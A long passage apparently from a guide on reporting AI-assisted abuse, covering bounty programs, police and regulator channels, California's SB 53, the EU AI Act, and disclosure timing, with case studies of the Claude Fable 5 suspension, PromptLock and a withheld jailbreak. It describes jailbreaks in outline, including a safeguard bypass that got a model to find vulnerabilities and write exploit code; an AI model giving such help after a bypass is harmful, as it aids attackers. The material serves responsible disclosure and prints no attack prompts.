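Facebook began paying for reports of misuse in April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an app. Facebook offered rewards to people with first-hand knowledge and proof that an app was passing on users' data for sale, theft, scams or political influence, even if they had not found a flaw in Facebook's code (Greene, 2018, *Data Abuse Bounty*).

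Meta's *Data Abuse Bounty Program* accepts only cases that involve more than 10,000 Facebook or Instagram users, definite abuse of their data, and facts Meta did not already know. Meta sets no maximum reward and has paid as much as $40,000 for good reports. It excludes malware and most scraping (the automated copying of data from web pages). The program was still on Meta's website in 2026, under terms last updated in 2024.

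Meta lists average rewards of $500 for apps that leak or misuse access tokens, $1,600 for misuse of data obtained through its official interface, and $37,250 for hidden data collection through code that developers add to their apps. It warns that investigations often take several months or longer. They can end with Meta closing the app, suing, or sending auditors to the company that bought or sold the data. It is hard to tell how many cases the program has uncovered, because the 2021 totals of about 25,000 submissions and more than 800 rewards cover Meta's whole bug bounty (Meta, 2021).

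Since 2018, Google has rewarded people who report methods of abuse, such as a way of using a product feature to harm people on a large scale. It excluded individual instances, such as a spam email or a link to malware, and sent those to the ordinary reporting forms (Google, 2018). By September 2020 the program had identified more than 750 problems, and Google raised the top reward from $5,000 to $13,337 (SecurityWeek, 2020). The program is probably still running, since Google still publishes its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* and Piao and colleagues found a channel for these reports in 2025.

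In August 2019 Google also began paying for evidence that outside developers were abusing people's data. *Expanding bug bounties on Google Play* (Bacchus, Porst and Mutchler, 2019) announced the program, which covered Android apps, Chrome extensions and projects that connect to Google accounts. Reporters needed "verifiably and unambiguous evidence", according to Help Net Security's *Google will pay for data abuse reports related to popular Android apps*. The top reward was $50,000, according to Vumetric's *Google Ups Product-Abuse Bug Bounties* (2020). It is unclear whether the program still runs. Google closed a related bounty for flaws in Android apps at the end of August 2024, but its notice, published by Android Authority, did not mention the data program.

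Reporting the dating-platform tool would probably earn nothing from any of these programs. Google's abuse-method program pays for reports that lead to "changes to the product code" (Google, 2020), so it might reward a report of a new way to mass-produce Google accounts but not a report about one scammer. If the builder had scraped profile photographs from Facebook, Meta would consider the case only if the dataset held personal details on more than 100,000 users and someone was actively misusing it, and any reward would go to charity.

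Still, Meta's program is the better model for an AI developer that wants to pay for reports about customers. Google's condition would exclude most capability misuse, as the AI bounties do, whereas Meta pays for information that lets it act against a person or company. Offering money could attract false accusations or tempt people to break into computers for proof. To address these risks, Meta threatens to ban people who knowingly submit false reports and refuses to reward anyone who broke the law. An AI developer would need to drop the 10,000-user threshold, because a stalking tool can seriously harm one person. It would also need a separate urgent channel, since nobody should wait months for a reward decision while a scam is running.

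### What to send, and which personal data to leave out

A platform can act fastest on a short report that its staff can check against their own records. For a whole system, it should contain:

- what the system does, whether it is running and when it was last active, with the time zone
- the names or addresses of the accounts it controls
- patterns that would reveal other accounts, such as repeated phrases, image files, email formats and network addresses
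- the number of people it seems to have contacted or harmed, and how the reporter arrived at that number
- how the reporter obtained the evidence, and what remains uncertain
- a request to preserve records and warn affected users
- the names of other organizations that have received the report.

A report to the platform needs only a sentence or two about the AI assistant's role. That role may explain why the messages vary so much, but the platform can remove a fake account without knowing which model helped create it.

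For the dating-platform tool, the message might begin: "A program is running fake accounts on your service and persuading users to send money. It was active yesterday at 21:40 UTC. We have 140 of its account names. Please save their records before closing them, and pass this to your fraud team."

The investigator should leave the victims' file out of this first message, along with any passwords, working API keys and access tokens. The platform needs the victims' usernames to warn them, but not their private conversations, bank details or home addresses, and many employees may be able to read a support inbox. Meta sensibly asks Data Abuse Bounty reporters to describe the misused data and send none of it unless Meta requests it. If staff need the full file later, they can arrange a secure transfer to a named person.

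The report should also leave out intimate images. A web address is normally enough for the platform to find them, and sending one avoids creating another copy. If any image may show a child, the discoverer should not copy or forward it, and should contact the police or a child-protection hotline.

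## When should a public authority be told?

A public authority can arrest the builder of an abuse system and force companies to hand over records. Anyone who discovers such a system should contact an authority early if somebody is in danger or still losing money. For most abuse systems, the authority to contact is the ordinary police, because the official channels set up for AI cover only very large harms or cases where an AI developer itself broke the law.

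| Recipient | What it acts on | What it is poorly suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Threats, stalking, extortion, fraud | Test results and jailbreaks that have harmed nobody |
| Fraud-reporting centers | Online fraud, especially recent payments | Emergencies |
| National cyber agencies and CERT/CC | Intrusions, malware, phishing, software flaws | Romance scams, harassment |
| AI regulators | Disasters involving the most advanced models, breaches of AI law by companies | One customer's scam |
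| Child-protection hotlines | Sexual images of children, including many made with AI | Other kinds of abuse |

### Police and fraud-reporting centers

Stalking, threats and extortion should be reported to the local police, or to the emergency number if an attack seems imminent. The police can protect the person being targeted without understanding the software. In the Jane Doe case, they arrested the man she had reported to OpenAI while she was, by her account, still waiting for the company's decision.

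Fraud usually has its own reporting center. In the United States it is the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes complaints from third parties as well as victims. People in England, Wales and Northern Ireland can use Report Fraud, the successor to Action Fraud, while people in Scotland report to Police Scotland. Many people who file never hear from an investigator, but the centers can still connect complaints that involve the same bank account or telephone number. IC3 also has a team that asks banks to freeze recent transfers, which works best within the first few days. A victim should call their own bank before filling in any form.

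The police can also stop evidence from being deleted. Under US federal law, a government agency can require an online service to preserve existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90, while it seeks a court order. A private person can ask a service to keep records but can't require it to. Since an AI developer may delete conversations after 30 days, a report to the police should begin with the developer's name, the account identifier and the times of the sessions, and suggest a preservation request. Officers who have never handled a case involving an AI assistant may not realize these records exist.

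American prosecutors have an added reason to take some of these cases. In his executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. The order also covers people who use AI during a break-in to further another crime. A romance scam run from a rented server would not qualify, but the dating-platform tool might, because it sits on a hacked machine. The investigator should therefore report the intrusion along with the fraud.

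Detectives may want the scam to keep running while they identify the builder, but victims may send more money each day it does. The investigator should ask the police whether warning the dating platform would harm the case. If they don't answer within a day, it seems right to warn the platform and the payment firms anyway. If the investigator works for a bank that detects fraud, the bank will probably have to file a suspicious activity report with the government. An American bank is not allowed to tell outsiders that it has filed one, but it can generally share the underlying facts.

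### Child sexual abuse material

Possessing or forwarding a sexual image of a child can be a crime even for someone who means to report it, so the usual advice to save everything does not apply to these images. British courts have treated downloading an image as "making" it. US federal law gives a defense to someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them, or reports them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This defense is too narrow to rely on when collecting evidence. Realistic images made with AI can fall under the same laws.

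In the United States, reports go to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes them to the police. American online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material there once they know about it. In the UK, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) accepts anonymous reports of web addresses and works to get illegal images removed. INHOPE, a network of hotlines, lists equivalents in other countries. Police in any country can take a report, and they should be the first call if a child may be in danger now.

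A report should give the web address or username, the name of the tool, the date and time, and a short account of how the person came across it. It should not include:

- the image, a screenshot of it or a thumbnail
- a blurred or cropped version
- an archive, database or disk copy that may contain such images
- a model file that someone has trained to produce them.

The same limits apply to a report to an AI developer or a targeted platform. If someone finds what looks like such an image on a computer, they should stop looking, write down where the file is and ask the police what to do before copying, moving or deleting anything. In the dating-platform example, the investigator would normally make sure the owner of the hacked server had kept a copy, but if the server held such an image, any further copy could be an offense.

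Nobody should test whether an assistant will make this material, because a successful test creates it. Anyone who suspects a model will make it can report the suspicion and the reason for it. If a model unexpectedly produces such an image, the user should stop and tell a hotline and the developer what happened, without attaching anything.

### Cyber agencies and technical threats

National cyber agencies are most useful when an abuse system attacks computers. The UK's NCSC accepts suspicious emails and website addresses from the public, and CISA, the main American civilian agency, accepts reports of intrusions. Either can warn an organization that the discoverer may not know how to contact, such as a water utility whose stolen passwords they have found.

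Reports of software flaws take a different route. CISA used to receive them through VINCE, a platform run by CERT/CC, but on September 17, 2026, it moved to its own system, VINCE-NT. Poireault (2026) reports in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* that the agency wants organizations to update their procedures and send new submissions there. Active cases were to move over during the following weeks, while closed ones stayed on the old platform.

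French (2026) reports in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* that CISA describes VINCE-NT as a tool for vulnerabilities "which may receive a CVE ID". That would exclude most jailbreaks. CERT/CC coordinated its 2025 jailbreak warning without a CVE number, but it is unclear whether CISA will be as flexible. Someone with a jailbreak that affects several developers should probably ask CERT/CC directly whether it will take the case.

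An abuse system may still exploit a software bug that belongs in VINCE-NT. If the dating-platform tool got past the sign-up checks through a bug in software that many websites use, the investigator could report the bug there and leave the scam to the police.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The June 2 executive order also gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Treasury was to work with the National Security Agency, CISA and the National Cyber Director, and with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that chose to take part. The clearinghouse was to coordinate scanning for vulnerabilities, confirm those found, and decide which to fix first. In July the White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities.

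Gold Eagle is the wrong place to report that an assistant helped a criminal. Although it originated in AI policy, it deals with flaws in ordinary software, which AI models now find in enormous numbers. It would cover an unpatched flaw that a criminal's attack code exploits, but not a jailbreak.

It is less clear whether an outsider can report such a flaw directly to Gold Eagle. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a law firm's analysis dated July 29, found no official guidance on how even companies could take part. It describes a separate platform that collects AI-generated reports and passes selected ones to VINCE. But according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), the White House had named VINCE itself as the intake mechanism.

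In August, CISA told people to keep using VINCE for traditional vulnerability disclosure. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, adds that active incidents should still go through the usual incident channels. VINCE-NT has replaced VINCE for reports to CISA, so an outsider reporting a software flaw should now start there. The report may then reach Gold Eagle's staff, but the clearinghouse doesn't seem to have its own public form.

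A flaw should also be reported to the software's maker. Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty specialist who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that CERT/CC did not have enough analysts for a program of this size. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers. CISA's takeover of the platform may have changed the staffing, but it does not remove the risk of hacking.

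### California's channel for critical safety incidents

California's law on the most advanced AI, SB 53, requires the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to take reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers and members of the public. In August 2026, the office's page about the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, linked to a secure portal where both groups could file confidentially.

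A report needs the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The second item will defeat most discoverers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, gives four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
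- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The second kind is the only one likely to cover a criminal's use of an assistant, and it depends on the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. A frontier model must materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion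 or theft if a human did it.

Fraud counts as theft here, so a scam bot could qualify, but the losses would have to exceed $1 billion. Even if the dating-app network had taken money from 25,000 people, they would have had to lose an average of more than $40,000 each. The network also employed human workers, who might count as meaningful oversight. The intrusions into Mexican government networks would probably fail the same test, because a person directed Claude throughout and nobody has shown damage on that scale.

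A jailbreak alone does not qualify either, because the definition requires harm except where the model itself deceives its developer. A universal jailbreak that got a model to give instructions for a chemical weapon would therefore not qualify until somebody used them and enough people were hurt.

The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later training. Outsiders usually cannot check this figure. The duty to report incidents applies to every developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue. CalMatters (2025) describes the law as covering only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but that threshold applies to some of the law's other duties.

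A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public have no deadline, but Cal OES isn't required to review their reports as it is with developers' reports.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law, which protects the people who file them but also prevents outsiders from seeing whether anyone acted. Cal OES must start producing anonymized annual summaries on January 1, 2027. Until then, it is hard to know whether the public portal has led to anything. Someone who believes an incident meets the definition should use the portal, but should call the police first if lives are at risk.

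### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so its reporting duties do not apply yet. The final version uses most of California's definitions, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but sets stricter deadlines. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), also from Wiley, explains that a developer will have 72 hours to report an incident after it determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also warn the police or a public safety agency within 24 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, notes that the office must also open a channel for the public, though it will be no better suited than California's to reporting a scam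 bot.

The European Union defines a serious incident much more broadly. Under its AI Act, one death can qualify, as can serious harm to one person's health or to property. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice that many of them have signed gives them two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. A stalking tool that led to one victim's serious injury could therefore count as a serious incident in Europe, though it would fall far below California's threshold.

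But the duty falls on the company, and an outsider who wants to tell the AI Office has few options. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the AI Office opened a whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025. The tool accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, but only from people with a professional connection to the provider, such as employees, contractors and shareholders. An employee who knew that a developer was hiding serious incidents could therefore use it, but the fraud investigator could not.

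The AI Office's other channel is open to anyone who gives a name and contact details. But the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the act, which set out the main duties of companies that supply general-purpose models, including the duty to report serious incidents. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate form for such complaints, but the general public does not. The AI Office may forward a complaint to a national authority if the complainant consents, and it will tell the complainant if the complaint is outside its remit.

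CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* points out that neither reporting channel replaces national authorities. In Europe too, the national police remain the obvious place to report the dating-platform tool.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Officials can act on a report about an AI model within a day, as they did in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 alongside Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that was available to a small group of trusted organizations. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

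Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and shared a report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received an order under export control law, which restricts the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using two of its models, one of which was Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

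The parties disagree about how serious the bypass was and about who refused to cooperate. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that evening, Anthropic described the findings as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said that other public models could find them without any bypass, and that the order gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models for narrow jailbreaks like this one, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

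David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave a very different account. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety," The Hacker News reported. Other officials described the export controls as a last resort after hours of talks.

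People close to Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the models and no earlier warning of a national security threat. That is hard to fully reconcile with the account of an official, who told Axios that talks began early on Friday. The Anthropic source described a call at 1 p.m. Both sides agree that Anthropic considered the bypass too minor to justify taking the model down.

An Amazon spokesperson told reporters that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model*, reports that it was unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to test Fable 5. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for feedback. If so, Amazon was responding to a request, which is different from bypassing the developer. It is also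 unclear whether Amazon had told Anthropic first.

Moussouris read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked questions that people defending computer systems normally ask. Her opinion carries weight because she read the report and has run disclosure programs for years. But Anthropic chose to show it to her, and she may not have seen whatever else the government had.

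The hurry may have had another cause. Semafor reported, from unnamed sources, that officials suspected a group linked to China of having used the same jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter with it. Use by a hostile group would not make the vulnerabilities any more dangerous if the group could have found them with another model.

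### What Anthropic's tests found

Anthropic published its test results on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which its filters had blocked as a precaution.

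Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the finding they examined had embarrassed it. The tests are specific enough for others with access to Amazon's report to check, and Moussouris's reading supports the same conclusion. Still, Anthropic's first statement mentioned the identification of vulnerabilities but not the exploit code, which made the finding sound slightly milder than it was.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers doing routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests.

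The government allowed some American organizations to resume using Mythos 5 on June 26. In a letter that day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the talks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder sits on Amazon's board. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 after almost three weeks offline.

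### Reporting a model to officials

The government's speed would have been valuable if the bypass had exposed Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. Officials had a warning from a credible company and a developer that did not want to withdraw its product. On Friday afternoon, they may not have been able to tell how serious the problem was.

On the public evidence, however, the response was disproportionate. The government removed a widely used product because of a technique that gave people little they could not get elsewhere. The legal tool was part of the problem, because export controls restrict who may use a model and do not require a developer to fix a particular weakness. The two sides also had no agreed way to measure how severe a jailbreak was, so officials could take "jailbreak" to mean a universal bypass when Anthropic meant something narrow. Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon,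 have since tried to address this with a severity scale.

The episode may also discourage AI developers from being transparent with the government, as Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, warned. Independent researchers might hesitate to report a small bypass if doing so could take away a tool that many defenders use.

Anyone reporting a jailbreak to officials can reduce this risk by describing how much difference it makes. The report should state what the model produced, how many attempts it took, and whether anybody is known to be using the technique. If it is safe, the reporter should also put the same request to an older model or a competitor's and include the result. The developer should normally get the same report at the same time or earlier, and the reporter should tell officials whether the developer has received it and what it replied. Anthropic has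 promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks itself, so officials may hear about a finding even if the reporter contacts only the company.

Few people will get the response that Amazon got, because its chief executive, Andy Jassy, could raise the matter with senior officials personally. A private citizen's report normally joins a queue. While waiting, that person should keep contacting the organizations that can interrupt the harm.

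## When should the finding be made public?

A discoverer should usually go public only after telling the people who can stop the harm. If people could avoid a scam or attack by knowing about it, the warning may need to follow within days. The discoverer can warn that a scam bot is active without explaining how its builder got an AI assistant to help. That explanation can come months later, and may never need to be published.

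### The case for publication

People can protect themselves from a scheme they recognize. In the dating-platform example, a news story that describes the bot's usual opening lines might reach victims who have left the platform for a private messaging app. Companies can use the same kind of warning. Microsoft, for example, published a search query for the SesameOp backdoor. Early notice also sometimes lets users take precautions while they wait for a patch, according to NZISM, the New Zealand government's security manual.

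Publication also reaches developers the discoverer never thought to contact. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research policy, covers GhostApproval, a flaw that the security company Wiz found in six AI coding assistants. The flaw let a malicious code repository mislead users about what they were approving. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed it, while two other vendors were still working on it. Anthropic disputed that it was a vulnerability, although it had added related warnings to Claude Code nine days before Wiz's report. Once the flaw was public, the maker of a seventh assistant could check its own product, and customers could compare the six responses.

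The third argument for publication is that it puts pressure on the company to act. If a company knows that a report will stay private forever, it can postpone the work with few consequences. This argument is good when the company could do something specific, such as closing an account or adding a missing check. It is weaker when nobody knows how to fix the problem, because the company may respond to public pressure with a hasty filter that blocks a lot of legitimate work.

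### The case against publication

Readers may copy what they learn. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warned in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) that reports on AI and biological threats "may unwittingly increase the very risks they seek to better understand". Some reports teach readers how to do something harmful, while others only draw attention to the idea. The Forum's members would often prefer less publicity, but the danger is real. Publishing a jailbreak is much more dangerous than describing a romance scam, which criminals have known how to run for decades.

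Publication can also alert the builder before the police or the platform have saved any records. Waiting a few days can reduce this risk if the recipients of the report use the time to preserve evidence.

Victims can suffer a second time if the report exposes them. The file on the hacked server contains private messages and payment records. Removing the names may not be enough, because a friend could recognize someone from the details of a conversation. The investigator should paraphrase the messages or ask the victims for permission to quote them.

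Finally, the discoverer may accuse the wrong party. The account in a log may be stolen, a reseller may have swapped one model for another, and what looks like criminal malware may belong to a university. A correction rarely reaches everybody who read the accusation.

### Publishing part of a finding

Much of this conflict disappears if the discoverer decides separately about each part of the finding.

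| What can be published | Who can use it | When to hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| That the abuse exists | Potential victims, platforms, payment firms | While the platform or the police are saving evidence |
| Which model helped | The model's developer and its customers | When the evidence rests on coding style or a builder's boast |
| What the model produced | Researchers judging how serious the help was | When it is working malware, weapons information or private data |
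| How the builder obtained the help | Developers testing their own models | Almost always, if the method still works |

For the dating-platform tool, the investigator could publish the warning signs as soon as the platform has saved its records. The model's name can wait until its developer has checked the sessions, since victims don't need it. The investigator can describe what the model produced without releasing the code, for example by writing "the assistant wrote the code that opens fake accounts." The method matters only if the sessions contain a jailbreak, and then it belongs in a private report to the affected developers.

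*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) used a similar division to report how well eight open-weight models withstand jailbreaks. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published an overall grade for each model and pooled results for each type of harm. It withheld the exact prompts, the code and even the names of the specific attacks. Because a published result cannot be withdrawn, the team judged each item by its worst realistic harm, not its typical harm. It considered how severe and reversible the harm could be, whether the content had any lawful purpose, and whether an attacker's main obstacle was a lack of information or a lack of materials.

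That last question is also useful for individual discoverers. A scammer already has all the materials and usually lacks only time, so a general description of the scam gives away very little. Someone trying to make a biological weapon may lack specialized knowledge, so a single answer from a model could matter.

The MLCommons team also held back each model's results for particular harms, but for a different reason, which was that it could not yet give reliable margins of error. A member organization had argued that results this sensitive must be accurate. Child-safety experts wanted the results on child sexual exploitation because organizations that respond to it could use them, and MLCommons expects to publish those results later. A person who has tested an assistant five times at home should be at least as careful before announcing that it "will build malware for anyone".

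When disclosure is partial, readers cannot check the claim for themselves. Maple and colleagues recommend keeping the full evidence securely and showing it to trusted reviewers, with timestamps that also protect the finder's credit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sensibly suggests that evaluators working inside AI companies indicate whether any redactions are material to their conclusions. A finder could do the same in one sentence: "I have left out the prompts, and a researcher at another organization has reproduced the result."

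### Timing for different findings

The best reason to publish early is that a working abuse system has victims. The risk that others will copy the system is usually modest, and the main reason to wait is to avoid alerting the builder. If the platform and the payment firms are acting, the public warning can follow within days. If the system threatens one identifiable person, as a stalking tool does, publication may not help that person, and they should decide whether it happens.

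Customers, regulators and other developers can use a test result to learn how a model behaves, and the result is usually still useful weeks later. Since there are no victims to warn, the discoverer can take time to repeat the test, tell the developer and publish the success rate with the model's version. Any malware that the model wrote should stay private.

Readers can copy a jailbreak more easily than any other finding, so the prompt should stay private while it works. A fix by one company does not make publication safe if the prompt also works on other companies' models, and publication may never be safe if it works on an open-weight model. The finder can still say publicly that a jailbreak exists, how broad it is and how long the developer took to respond.

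Fixed deadlines, such as the 45 or 90 days common in coordinated vulnerability disclosure, work well for flaws that someone can patch. Suppose a missing check lets banned users open new accounts, and a researcher gives the company 60 days. By the deadline, the company has either added the check or had a fair chance to.

Suppose the finding is that a model writes persuasive romantic messages on request. The model will almost certainly still write them after a 60-day delay, because the developer can't block them without also blocking fiction and dating advice. Waiting also wouldn't hide this from scammers, who can ask the model themselves. For a general capability like this, the discoverer should ask what readers could do with the information now and whether keeping it secret would protect anyone.

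### Transluce's policy and the AEF-1 standard

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, makes a similar distinction in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026), which divides the flaws its researchers find into security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws.

Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. It may also tell other developers whose systems could share the flaw. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. It must also be able to cause concrete, near-term harm by giving malicious people meaningful help, and have a specific, feasible technical fix. The category covers traditional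 software flaws and a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks and serious weaknesses related to cyberattacks or biology.

Most other problems with a model's conduct, including manipulation, deception, extremism and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), count as behavioral flaws. Transluce decides case by case whether to publish these and whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the waiting period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public in the meantime. If publicity would help consumers choose a safer product without helping criminals much, Transluce has a reason to publish without waiting.

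This is a good policy, but universal jailbreaks fit its first category awkwardly. Transluce limits that category to problems with a specific and feasible fix, and developers often manage only a partial defense against jailbreaks. The 60-day limit still makes sense if it applies to describing the problem and not to releasing the prompts. The exceptions allow for that, since Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, especially when nobody can patch the system.

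Transluce may also skip advance notice to a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. If Transluce has signed a confidentiality agreement to get special access to a model, that agreement may override Transluce's own disclosure policy.

The policy covers flaws that Transluce finds in its own evaluations, not criminals' servers that someone finds by chance. The fraud investigator could still use the policy's questions about behavioral flaws, because a model that helped by answering polite, routine requests probably has no single defect to fix.

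Transluce wrote the policy to satisfy AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluations. According to Transluce, requirement 5.4 requires evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, released the standard on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, also follows practices that expand on AEF-1.

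A published policy is useful because developers know in advance what an evaluator will do, and the public can notice if the evaluator doesn't do it. But it can't guarantee that evaluators will publish embarrassing results. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes the standard's rules on independence, partly because they can't stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. The same pressure could make an evaluator slow to publish, though the criticism is not about requirement 5.4. A discoverer who has never worked with the developer doesn't face this pressure.

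### PromptLock, the ransomware that came from a university

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock, in samples on VirusTotal (ESET, 2025). Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files and demands payment. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write scripts that searched for, copied and encrypted files.

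The program was a New York University research prototype that did not work outside the laboratory. The research team told iTnews that it had uploaded the files to VirusTotal during routine testing without clearly marking their academic origin (*Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*).

ESET's press release of August 27 already called PromptLock a proof of concept, and its researchers said they had not seen it in any real attack. But people repeated the phrase "first AI-powered ransomware". On the same day, Witts (2025), in *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers*, told readers that ESET had found it "in the wild", which normally means that criminals are using it. ESET added a correction on September 3, after the NYU researchers contacted it. Two days later, Mexico Business News' *ESET Unveils PromptLock* (2025) still presented PromptLock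 as a new ransomware variant.

More checking might not have revealed the source. Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) dates the NYU paper to about the same week as ESET's announcement, so a search of the academic literature might have found nothing. OpenAI could not have matched the program to a customer either, because the model ran locally.

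ESET could have asked university researchers and other security companies whether anyone recognized the files. That might have worked, since the NYU team came forward quickly once it heard about the files. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says ESET learned the truth within two days, although ESET's correction came about a week after its press release. Since there were no known attacks, a week of private inquiries would have done the public very little harm.

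The evidence did support a narrower announcement. ESET knew what the program could do and which model it called, and both claims still held after the correction. ESET did not know who had written the program or why. A headline such as "Researchers find prototype of AI-powered ransomware, author unknown" would have remained true. The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, later recorded that the prototype had caused no actual harm.

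The NYU team could have prevented the confusion more easily than ESET could have. Anyone who builds a harmful program as a test should put a plain label and a contact address inside the file before uploading it to a service that other researchers search.

### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

Some finders keep a jailbreak private because they fear how governments will respond. In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, claimed to have a universal jailbreak but declined to release it, citing the risk of more model bans. The fear had some basis, since Claude Fable 5 had been suspended the month before.

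By early December, no developer or government agency appeared to have confirmed the jailbreak, and it was not publicly known whether Pliny had reported it privately. The claim may be true, but outsiders have no good way to tell. Pliny's earlier claim about Fable 5, in June, came with published examples, but even those did not settle the matter. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards.

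Events at OpenAI that month suggest that a universal jailbreak can become public without causing a ban. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol widely on July 9, after limiting it to selected partners at the government's request. In the accompanying documentation, OpenAI disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, which "were often developed within hours". *Policy Pulse* considered this arguably worse than Amazon's finding about Fable 5, yet the release went ahead.

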